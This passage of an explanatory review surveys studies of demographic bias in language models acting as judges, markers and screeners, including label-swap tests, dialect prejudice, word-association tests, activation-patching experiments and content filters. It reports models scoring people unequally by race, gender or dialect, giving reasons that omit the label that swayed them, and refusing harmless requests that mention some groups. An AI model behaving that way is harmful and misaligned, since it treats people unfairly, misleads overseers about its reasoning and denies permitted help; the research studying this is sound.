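If a judge picks the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when its author is labelled "educated" and in 25 when its author is labelled "uneducated", the rate is the difference, 35 percentage points. The cue acknowledgment rate is the percentage of the judge's reasons that mention the label.

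Gender labels shifted verdicts by between 6 points towards women and 4 points towards men, with no consistent direction. Ethnicity labels also had small and inconsistent effects. The shift was 3 points towards white authors for Qwen3 235B on factual answers, for example, and 8 points towards Black authors for Llama 3 70B on stories. The education labels had much larger effects, especially on stories:

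| Judge | Shift towards "educated" author | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 74 points | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% |

The results for gender and ethnicity are weaker evidence of fairness than they look. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but their formula gives a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the callback gap. The samples are also too small to detect modest effects. If one verdict in ten changed, a test with 100 pairs would reliably detect only a net shift of about 9 points or more, several times the gap that GPT-3.5-turbo showed in hiring. The test rules out a gender effect close in size to the education effect, but it could have missed a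 smaller one.

The judges' reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced their verdicts. Gender never appeared in the reasons, and on stories education rarely did, even when it had changed many verdicts. On factual answers, education appeared more often in two judges' reasons (58 per cent of Gemma's and 76 per cent of Qwen's). But ethnicity also appeared in 25 and 46 per cent of their reasons, although it shifted their verdicts by 0 and 3 points overall. A label can also influence a judge without ever appearing in its reasons. Explanations of hiring decisions can likewise leave out race. Checking a judge for bias therefore requires swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts.

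### Names in filenames and faces in pictures

A model may infer who wrote something from a detail the user hardly notices, such as a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, asked three recent models to score the writing quality of four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen", and collected 152 scores for each combination of model, document and filename.

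On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored documents 0.05 points lower under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", and GPT-6.1 Sol scored them the same. But the name had larger effects on particular documents. Gemini scored an economics exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and an extract from a popular book 0.35 points lower. With so many repetitions, chance can't easily explain differences this large. This resembles the hiring tests in which GPT-5.4-mini often changed its decision when the name changed but favoured neither race overall.

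Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts that chat models had written. He estimated that about 63 per cent of the variation due to filenames was consistent from one text to another for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but only 18 per cent for Claude. A writer therefore can't rely on the average effect to predict whether a name will lower their marks.

One name can't stand for a whole ethnic group, and "Sergey" is a Russian name, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models treat Asian writers relative to, say, white British ones. The models also received the filename as text in the prompt. In a small follow-up with Claude, uploading an actual file changed the effect of the label.

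Baldwin (2025), in *Implicit Biases in Large Vision–Language Models in Classroom Contexts*, placed lecture excerpts inside images of classrooms and told ChatGPT-4o to rate only the text. Its ratings still varied systematically with the race and sex of the teacher in the picture.

### How style and status can disadvantage a group

A model can mark one group lower without responding to race. Suppose that 40 per cent of the essays from one ethnic group contain non-native phrasing, compared with 5 per cent from another, and that the essays are otherwise equally good. If that phrasing lowers a score by 1.35 points, as it did with Llama 3.3, the first group will score 0.47 points lower on average (0.35 × 1.35), about nine times the average effect of "Chen" in Popov's test. Changing the names on the essays would not reveal this gap, just as it would not reveal the licence rule in the earlier hiring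 example.

Whether the penalty is unfair depends on what the mark is meant to measure. An English composition teacher may reasonably deduct points for grammar, while a history teacher may care only about the argument. Jadhav and colleagues told the models to ignore style, so the penalty in their test was an error under the marking instructions.

It is harder to say whether a preference for prestigious universities is a bias. Howell and colleagues call it one because the papers were identical, so the university's name added no information about their quality. But a reviewer doesn't know that the papers are identical and can't check whether someone ran an experiment carefully, so it might treat a well-equipped university as weak evidence that they did. In the ICLR test, Gemini reasoned this way when it raised a concern about the University of Lagos's resources. This reasoning puts researchers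 in poorer countries at a disadvantage, however good their work is.

It also relies on the model's expectations being accurate. Howell and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the authors in their experiment. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6 per cent of the men and 31.1 per cent of the women. The actual figures for full-time teaching staff at American universities in 2022–23 were 53.7 and 40.8 per cent. A reviewer that judged papers by such expectations would penalise women more than the real gap in tenure would imply.

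## Does bias remain when race and gender are only implied?

Bias can remain, depending on how race and gender are implied. Researchers call bias explicit when race or gender is stated, and implicit when it appears in associations or decisions where race or gender is only hinted at. Models up to GPT-4 judged people harshly for writing in a Black American dialect, although they described Black people warmly when asked directly. Yet most recent models show little or no bias against applicants with Black names, which also only imply race.

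### The same words in two dialects

The founding experiment is in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and is associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

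They put one version at a time into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 models, most of them small and old by today's standards. The newest was GPT-4.

When researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the five words it associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only dialect implied the speaker's race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

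When the models matched speakers to jobs, they linked the dialect least with jobs such as professor, economist and psychologist, and most with cook, soldier and guard. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they preferred to convict 68.7 per cent of the time when it was in the dialect and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they preferred a death sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for the dialect and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

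These rates are weak evidence of how a model would decide a real case, because the models saw only a tweet and no court would try someone on that alone. The published figures also combine the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets, which differ in content as well as dialect, though the two sets gave consistent results.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were biased against non-standard writing in general, as the essay markers in the previous section were. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English could explain the results. Single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to" or a missing "is", were enough to bring out the stereotypes.

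### What human feedback changed

To see whether post-training helps, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They took the five words each model associated most strongly with African Americans, or with speakers of the dialect, and scored how favourable the words were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −0.22 | 1.05 |
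| Race implied by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement in the second row could be due to chance. With samples this small, the true improvement could be nearly half a point, but that would still be far less than the 1.27 points in the first row.

Hofmann and colleagues think that the difference comes from what developers know to look for. Open racism is easy to recognise, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters mark it down. Few people notice prejudice against a dialect, so it gets past both the filters and the raters. They also say that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. But the results could arise without deliberate concealment if the training covered only questions about race and so improved only those answers. The comparison also involves just one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

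### Word associations

Researchers can test for implicit bias through word associations as well as dialect. Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" and when it shares one with "unpleasant". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for chat models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each.

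In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" to seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the stereotyped share of each group's words and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every pairing went against it. In a test of race, GPT-4 scored 1, pairing all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The same model had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions in a standard test of explicit bias. Across eight models from 2023 and early 2024, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

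An association need not affect a decision, though. A model could link "wedding" with "Julia" because the words often occur together and still assess Julia's job application fairly. For much the same reason, psychologists disagree about how well the human test predicts behaviour.

Bai and colleagues therefore also had models make decisions. A model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. The odds that its decision followed the stereotype were 2.68 times as high when its association score was one point higher.

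That link is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured it by putting the word test and the decision in a single prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second. The decisions also mirrored the word lists, as the paper acknowledges, and there was little else to base them on. GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

### Reasoning weakens some associations

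The word test normally gives a model no chance to review its answer. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings when asked whether it could be wrong. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning before answering has a similar effect. They used 15 of the stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and ran each 50 times.

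| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The large fall for Claude is more convincing than the one for OpenAI, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one Claude model but had to compare two different OpenAI models. Reasoning made no difference to associations without a social meaning, such as the one between "cause" and unpleasant words, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned about fairness in post-training, but they didn't examine the reasoning itself.

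### Several tasks for the same groups

If post-training suppresses only obvious bias, a model should stereotype less when a question is openly about group identity than when it isn't. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with about 45,000 prompts covering race, gender, caste, religion and five other kinds of group. In the explicit tasks, a model chose which of two people should get a role or resource, or which of two sentences about them was more plausible. The implicit tasks included completing sentences and filling in blanks.

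The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice, so 0.5 means no preference:

stereotype score = stereotyped choices ÷ answered prompts

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models go against stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, but their own averages contradict this for four of the seven models. In the table, the first two score columns cover all nine kinds of group, and the last two cover all the tasks.

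| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

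Scores also differ widely between tasks of the same type, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.996 on one implicit task, filling in blanks, but 0.07 on another, assigning two people to a higher-status and a lower-status role. The study's better-supported finding is that one test can't establish how biased a model is.

The instructions for some of the tasks came close to requesting the stereotype. Models were instructed to decide "based on common societal perceptions" in the role task and to pick the most "contextually logical" group in the blanks task, so they could answer both by reporting what people tend to believe. The score also leaves out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9 per cent of the explicit decisions and chose the privileged group in all 1,227 that it answered.

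Four of these models were also tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, and their stereotyping doesn't seem to carry over to decisions about job applicants. Grok-4.1-fast had some of the highest race scores here, but in hiring it slightly favoured Black names, if anything. This may be because a CV gives a model qualifications to judge, while these tasks gave it little except the person's group.

When filling in blanks about race, models also refused more of the prompts with a negative description (13.6 per cent) than of those with a positive one (3.4 per cent). Such refusals would more often stop a model from calling one group criminal than from reserving "respected" for another. They would rarely occur in a reference or a performance review, where nearly everything is praise.

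### How users phrase their requests

A user's dialect or style can also imply race or gender. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity on two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They asked the models to complete each of 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia text in one sentence. In some requests the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The study measured how well models serve users, so it is only indirect evidence of how models judge people.

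Gemma failed to answer 7.5 percentage points more often when users said they were Black than when they said they were white. The failures nearly disappeared when users wrote in dialect instead of stating their race. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets round the model's safeguards.

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the fall came from removing the personal introduction. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to a fragment of a sentence. It evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no stated identity, so the dialect did no better than standard English. Users who said they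 were white or Singaporean also got many evasions (848 between them). Qwen never refused, and each dialect had only one wording, so these results may not apply to other models or phrasings.

The evidence on gender comes from *It's How You Ask*, published by Van Koevering and Field in August 2026. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One style had features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". In this style, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together". The other style was more direct.

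Four older models (GPT-4 and versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) tended to answer the first style in simpler, less formal language. The effect was clearest in emails and job applications. Politeness didn't change, and only GPT-4's emails were clearly shorter by word count. Some of the difference may come from text outside the documents. In the paper's example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opens with a friendly offer of help before the draft, which would lower a formality score.

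The researchers then asked the models to sign the document with a man's or a woman's name, and the name had no effect. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. But if the models were responding to gender, the name should have had at least a small effect, so they were more likely responding to the style itself. Women who write this way could still be worse off, because an applicant who asks tentatively may get a plainer cover letter, which another model may then mark down.

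### Do safeguards fail because the model misses race?

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the gap between explicit and implicit bias. It argues that post-training makes a model less likely to interpret an ambiguous word as a reference to race, and that when the model doesn't recognize race, the safeguards it learned for racial questions don't activate.

They first compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But in word-association prompts, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 per cent would show no preference. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the post-trained model's share was only 38.5 per cent. When the prompt stated that "black" and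 "white" were colours, the share was 93.6 per cent, close to the 91.4 per cent without that statement, which suggests that the model was already treating "black" as a colour.

To check this, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, using a method called activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-association prompt and inserted them into a second prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how far the insertion changed the probability, P, of each answer:

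race-blind score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

A positive score means that the activations carry the idea of colour more than that of race.

| Words in the original prompt | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unexplained | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially distinctive names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

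The base model kept both meanings open. The post-trained model treated the unexplained words as colours, although it recognised race readily in names.

#### Making the model more aware of race

If the model is biased because it fails to represent race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues tested this on the 8B model in two ways. First, they replaced the model's own activations during the word tests with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". The average share of biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The replacement reduced bias most in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32.

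They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. When they changed only the early layers, biased answers fell to 42.3 per cent, and agreement with openly racist statements fell from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. The share of replies that gave no clear answer rose from 0.7 to 3.7 per cent, or to about 17 per cent when they changed the late layers or all layers. A later section covers the opposite approach, editing a model to remove its representation of race.

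#### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments are good evidence that post-training changed how Llama 3 interprets "black" and "white". They are weaker evidence about the safeguards, which nobody observed directly. The 8B model agreed with 61.1 per cent of the openly racist statements before the intervention, so its safeguards were weak even when the question was about race. The 70B model's safeguards were much stronger, but the researchers didn't try the intervention on it.

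The results of each intervention also have another possible explanation. Substituting activations could have reduced the score on the word test by disrupting the model, because a model that paired the words at random would score 50 per cent, just as an unbiased one would. Inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would have tested this. Disruption can't explain why fine-tuning also reduced explicit bias. But one of the fine-tuning answers describes how Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias". Examples like this may have taught the model to avoid racist answers as well as to notice race.

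The findings of Apsel and Jones fit fairly well with the proposed mechanism, in which a model has to recognise a social meaning before it can correct for it. Reasoning reduced bias least for words about skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many meanings unrelated to people, and most for the link between race and guilt.

Even if the mechanism is right, it explains only part of implicit bias. A model that links the colour black with "awful" hasn't judged a person, although Sun, Mao and colleagues count any pairing that could plausibly be racial as bias. The bias against Black people disappeared when the test used names, which are closer to what an employer's system would process. The tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment didn't depend on a word with two meanings, so a different process may have produced the prejudice against dialect.

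### Evidence from newer models

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a July commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), argues that post-training leaves covert bias intact and that many biases grow with each generation of models. For race and gender, it relies heavily on Hofmann and colleagues and on Bai and colleagues, and the newest models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Hofmann and colleagues did find more dialect prejudice in larger models, but larger models aren't necessarily newer.

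The hiring tests with names don't show this growth, even in 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apsel and Jones still found word associations in the 2025 models they tested, though reasoning greatly reduced them in two of the four families. Kumar and colleagues tested recent models, but none of the largest from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The dialect results on job matches and verdicts come from older models, none newer than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The 2026 dialect study used two small models and didn't ask them to judge anyone. The reassuring results with names don't show whether newer models judge people differently by dialect, because those tests didn't vary it.

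## Can a content filter remove biased judgements?

A content filter can stop a chat model from insulting a group or ranking people by race, but it can't correct an unfair score. Filters normally check one request or answer at a time, so they can't detect bias that appears only as a difference between answers. Some filters also treat groups unequally. A model that refuses most questions about race and gender is hard to test for bias.

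### Kinds of filter

| Kind of filter | What it takes as input | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Makes the model decline to answer |
| Request classifier | The user's request | Blocks the request before the model answers |
| Answer classifier | The answer, sometimes with the request | Withholds the answer |
| Word list | The words in a request or answer | Blocks or flags any text with a listed word |
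| Rewriter | A request or a finished answer | Replaces some of the wording |

Models learn some refusals in post-training. Other safeguards run beside the model, such as a classifier that scores text for harm and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) point out in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* that outsiders don't know how companies build these safeguards, so it is often unclear which kind caused a refusal.

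Word lists are easy to run but ignore meaning. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) checked chat models' answers with HurtLex, a list of hateful words that includes "can". Their software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so HurtLex flagged all 154 refusals in the study.

In *Adding Guardrails to Advanced Chatbots*, Wang and Singh (2023) suggested rewriting biased requests before the model answers them, and replacing gendered words in its answers with neutral ones. Changing "she" to "they" in a reference letter would hide the candidate's gender from the next reader, but any weaker praise due to bias would remain.

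### Why a filter misses a biased score

Suppose a model scores two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and gives one 7 out of 10 and the other 6. Neither score contains anything for a content filter to block, so the employer receives both and the gap remains.

In symbols, a classifier gives each request x and answer y a harm score, s(x, y), and blocks the answer if

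s(x, y) > t

where t is the threshold. Bias depends on something else, which is how the answers to x compare with the answers to x′, the same request with a different race or gender. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because a filter that blocked this 6 would also block every 6 that an applicant deserved. To recognise the 6 as unfair, the filter would need the score that the same application gets under the other name, and nobody has asked the model for it.

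A filter could catch the bias if the model gave race or gender as its reason. But a model's reasons often leave out the label that changed its verdict, as in the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues.

Kashif and colleagues showed that sophisticated tools have this blind spot as well as crude ones. They asked three small models 720 questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about working with them. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused far more often when the person was North Korean. In the first set of questions, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

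The researchers then ran every refusal through seven tools for detecting bias: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four chat models acting as judges. None identified the gap. One judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals as biased, and for 10 of them the reason it gave was that refusing was itself a form of unequal service. But it gave the same reason for refusals concerning Americans, because it assessed each answer separately and had no information about which group the model refused more often.

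The tools were more useful on answers that weren't refusals. In the first set of questions, the same judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. But the researchers, not the judge, made that comparison by adding up the flags for each group. Their method also requires individual answers to contain something worth flagging, and a bare score doesn't.

### What filters do stop

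Filters work better when the bias is visible in a single request or answer. In March 2023, Wang and Singh asked ChatGPT to write code that judged whether someone was a good programmer based on their race, gender or age, or on two of these together. It objected on ethical grounds to every request that mentioned race, and to the one about gender alone. Refusal is the right response to a request like this because there is no fair way to make the judgement.

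However, the refusals were inconsistent. ChatGPT raised no objection to judging programmers by age, or by gender and age together. When asked to use both, it wrote a rule that accepted men over 30 and women over 25. It declined to write interview questions based on race and gender, but answered a request with the same aim in a different form. The December 2022 tests had also shown that a refusal can depend more on the form of a request than on what it would do.

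Later models rarely produce openly hateful text in standard tests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open models. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.11 per cent of the hateful prompts when one model judged the answers, and to 1.12 per cent when another did. Both rates are low, but the tenfold difference shows that they depend heavily on the judge.

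Safety training may also change how a model explains its answers, as well as making it refuse some requests. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had its safeguards removed. When questions were in African American English, the version without safeguards gave explanations that scored 11 per cent higher for ease of reading. The paper interprets this as a sign that safeguards limit a tendency to simplify for speakers of the dialect. This is weak evidence, because explanations for questions in standard English may have become simpler too.

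Refusing to judge doesn't solve the problem when the task is legitimate, such as screening job applications. Nearly every CV contains a name, which can suggest the applicant's race or gender, so a filter that blocked judgements of any application with a demographic cue would leave the employer with almost no screening.

### Comparing answers before using them

A system that judged each application under several names could catch bias that an ordinary filter misses, but it would cost more to run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used this design to test models on medical questions. Each question had one version with no demographic details and six with different combinations of race and sex, so each model had to answer seven times.

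Random variation increases the number of answers needed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, measured this variation separately because answers can differ between runs even at temperature zero. An employer that ran each of seven versions five times would need 35 answers per applicant.

A gap between scores also doesn't show which score is right. The system could report the average score across all the versions, which would be the same whichever name was on the original. That would remove the effect of the name, but not of cues the system left in place, such as dialect or college.

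Written assessments are harder to equalise. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tried to equalise 660 pairs of climate messages that chat models had written, with one message in each pair for men and one for women. One model rewrote a message after reading its partner, and a second accepted the change only if the pair became more alike. A third model then rated the remaining difference from 0 to 3. The average rating across all pairs, including those left unchanged, fell by about 0.02 points when the system could change one message per pair and 0.03 when it changed both.

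These reductions are tiny, and improving one measure could worsen another. In Islam's study, the gap in rated assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth grew when the gap in a score for persuasive language narrowed. The messages addressed men and women but did not assess them, so results might differ for references.

### Unequal refusals

A filter can introduce bias if it protects some groups more than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for requests to demean a group, then filled in each template once for each of 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

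The models most often refused to demean Mexicans, Jews and transgender people. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians, the French, Taoists, and men and women in general. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, as its refusal rates didn't differ significantly between groups. The study didn't test race directly.

Gemini also has a separate filter that developers can adjust. Switching it from off to a setting that blocks only text with a high probability of harm made no significant difference, which suggests that most of Gemini's refusals came from the model's training.

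These results suggest that a demeaning remark about a Canadian applicant would be more likely to get past the safeguards than the same remark about a Mexican one. They provide no evidence of a similar gap between men and women, and little evidence about ordinary scores, which contain no such remarks.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 short introductions from invented users, followed by sensitive requests. The model refused requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat in tests, more often for women than for men, and more often for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups. It also refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the user's politics, rejecting 76 per cent of right-leaning requests from liberals and 44 per cent of those from conservatives.

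The political result is more convincing than the gender result. Each group had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT. Two sets of introductions for the same race sometimes got significantly different refusal rates on requests for restricted information, so the gap between men and women may come partly from other details in their introductions. GPT-3.5 is also too old to show how current models behave.

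### Refusing harmless requests

Some models refuse harmless text because it mentions a group. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61 per cent of harmless prompts overall. In one case, a user said they were proud to be Jewish, and an older version of Llama responded by declining to say anything discriminatory.

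A model that refuses more isn't necessarily safer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers was close to zero (−0.03). The table shows results from OR-Bench, a test that includes many harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
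| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Some models were also more likely to produce harmful text about disabled people than about racial or religious groups. Airavata had the highest rate, at 8.99 per cent for prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training has concentrated on the most publicly discussed groups, but they couldn't examine the training data. They tested only open models. The larger ones rarely refused harmless requests, with Llama 3.3 70B refusing 0.26 per cent of those in OR-Bench.

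None of these tests used job applications. But if a screening model refused to score a CV because it mentioned a Jewish student society, and the employer's software treated a missing score as a rejection, the applicant would miss out on an interview because of the safeguard.

### Dialect that filters mistake for harm

Classifiers can be biased against a dialect, much like the models in the previous section. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained to detect hate speech were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training examples. These people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

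Newer filters can wrongly flag harmless text in a dialect either more or less often than in standard English. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested image-generator filters, which block written descriptions that seem harmful. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 descriptions into five dialects. An open classifier called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless descriptions in standard English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English, but only 8.0 per cent in Jamaican English.

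OpenAI's Moderation API, which gives text separate scores for different kinds of harm, made the opposite error. It detected 30.0 per cent of the harmful descriptions in standard English and 26.9 per cent of those in African American English. To check whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard text until it differed from the original about as much as the dialect version did. The typos didn't have the same effect, so features of the dialects seem to cause the difference. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect reduced the gap.

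Developers also use filters to clean training text. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

### How refusals hide bias from a test

A bias test compares a model's answers, so a model that refuses most of the questions can look fair even if it is biased. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) showed this for models that can read images in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 300 prompts from each of four earlier tests, which ask questions about the people in a picture, such as who is more intelligent. Depending on the test, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49 and 97 per cent of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none to between 81 and 100 per cent.

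The researchers then attached a photo, presented it as the user's own, and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person. Refusals fell to zero, and all 20 models they tested showed some bias. For example, stories featured mechanics more often for male users and nurses more often for female users.

GPT-5's stories scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race on a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 100 (the largest possible difference). These figures probably overstate the bias, because the scale has no negative values and random variation alone would produce a score above zero. The stories also reveal assumptions about people rather than judgements of their work. But they show that refusing to answer questions about a person's appearance doesn't stop a model from using it elsewhere.

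*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of text-only tests. Many of these tests count a refusal as a fair answer, so they can miss preferences that remain in the model.

Discarding the refusals also loses information, but scoring them as ordinary answers can be worse, because it can make bias against the group refused more often look smaller. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about group A and 90 of 100 about group B, and a judge flags 30 of the answers about A and 18 of those about B. The flag rates among the answers are 50 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. If the tester includes the refusals and the judge passes them all, the rates fall to 30 and 18 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

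Kashif and colleagues found this effect in their data. Including the refusals reduced one judge's ratio for North Koreans and Americans from 2.38 to 2.03. The refusals came from a single small model, and international sanctions may explain some of its caution about North Korea, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

An early version of the researchers' refusal detector missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. In the second set of questions, the error made the model appear to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true figure was 1.76.

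Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in the answers. They also recommend a separate count of answers that open with a disclaimer, because these followed a different pattern. In the first set of questions, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans.

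## Does telling a model not to discriminate work?

It often helps, but not reliably. Anti-bias prompts, which tell a model to ignore race and gender or not to discriminate, worked well in short invented scenarios. In more realistic hiring tests, models given these prompts still favoured Black candidates and women, often by several percentage points, and their written explanations showed no sign of this bias.

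### The early case for anti-bias prompts

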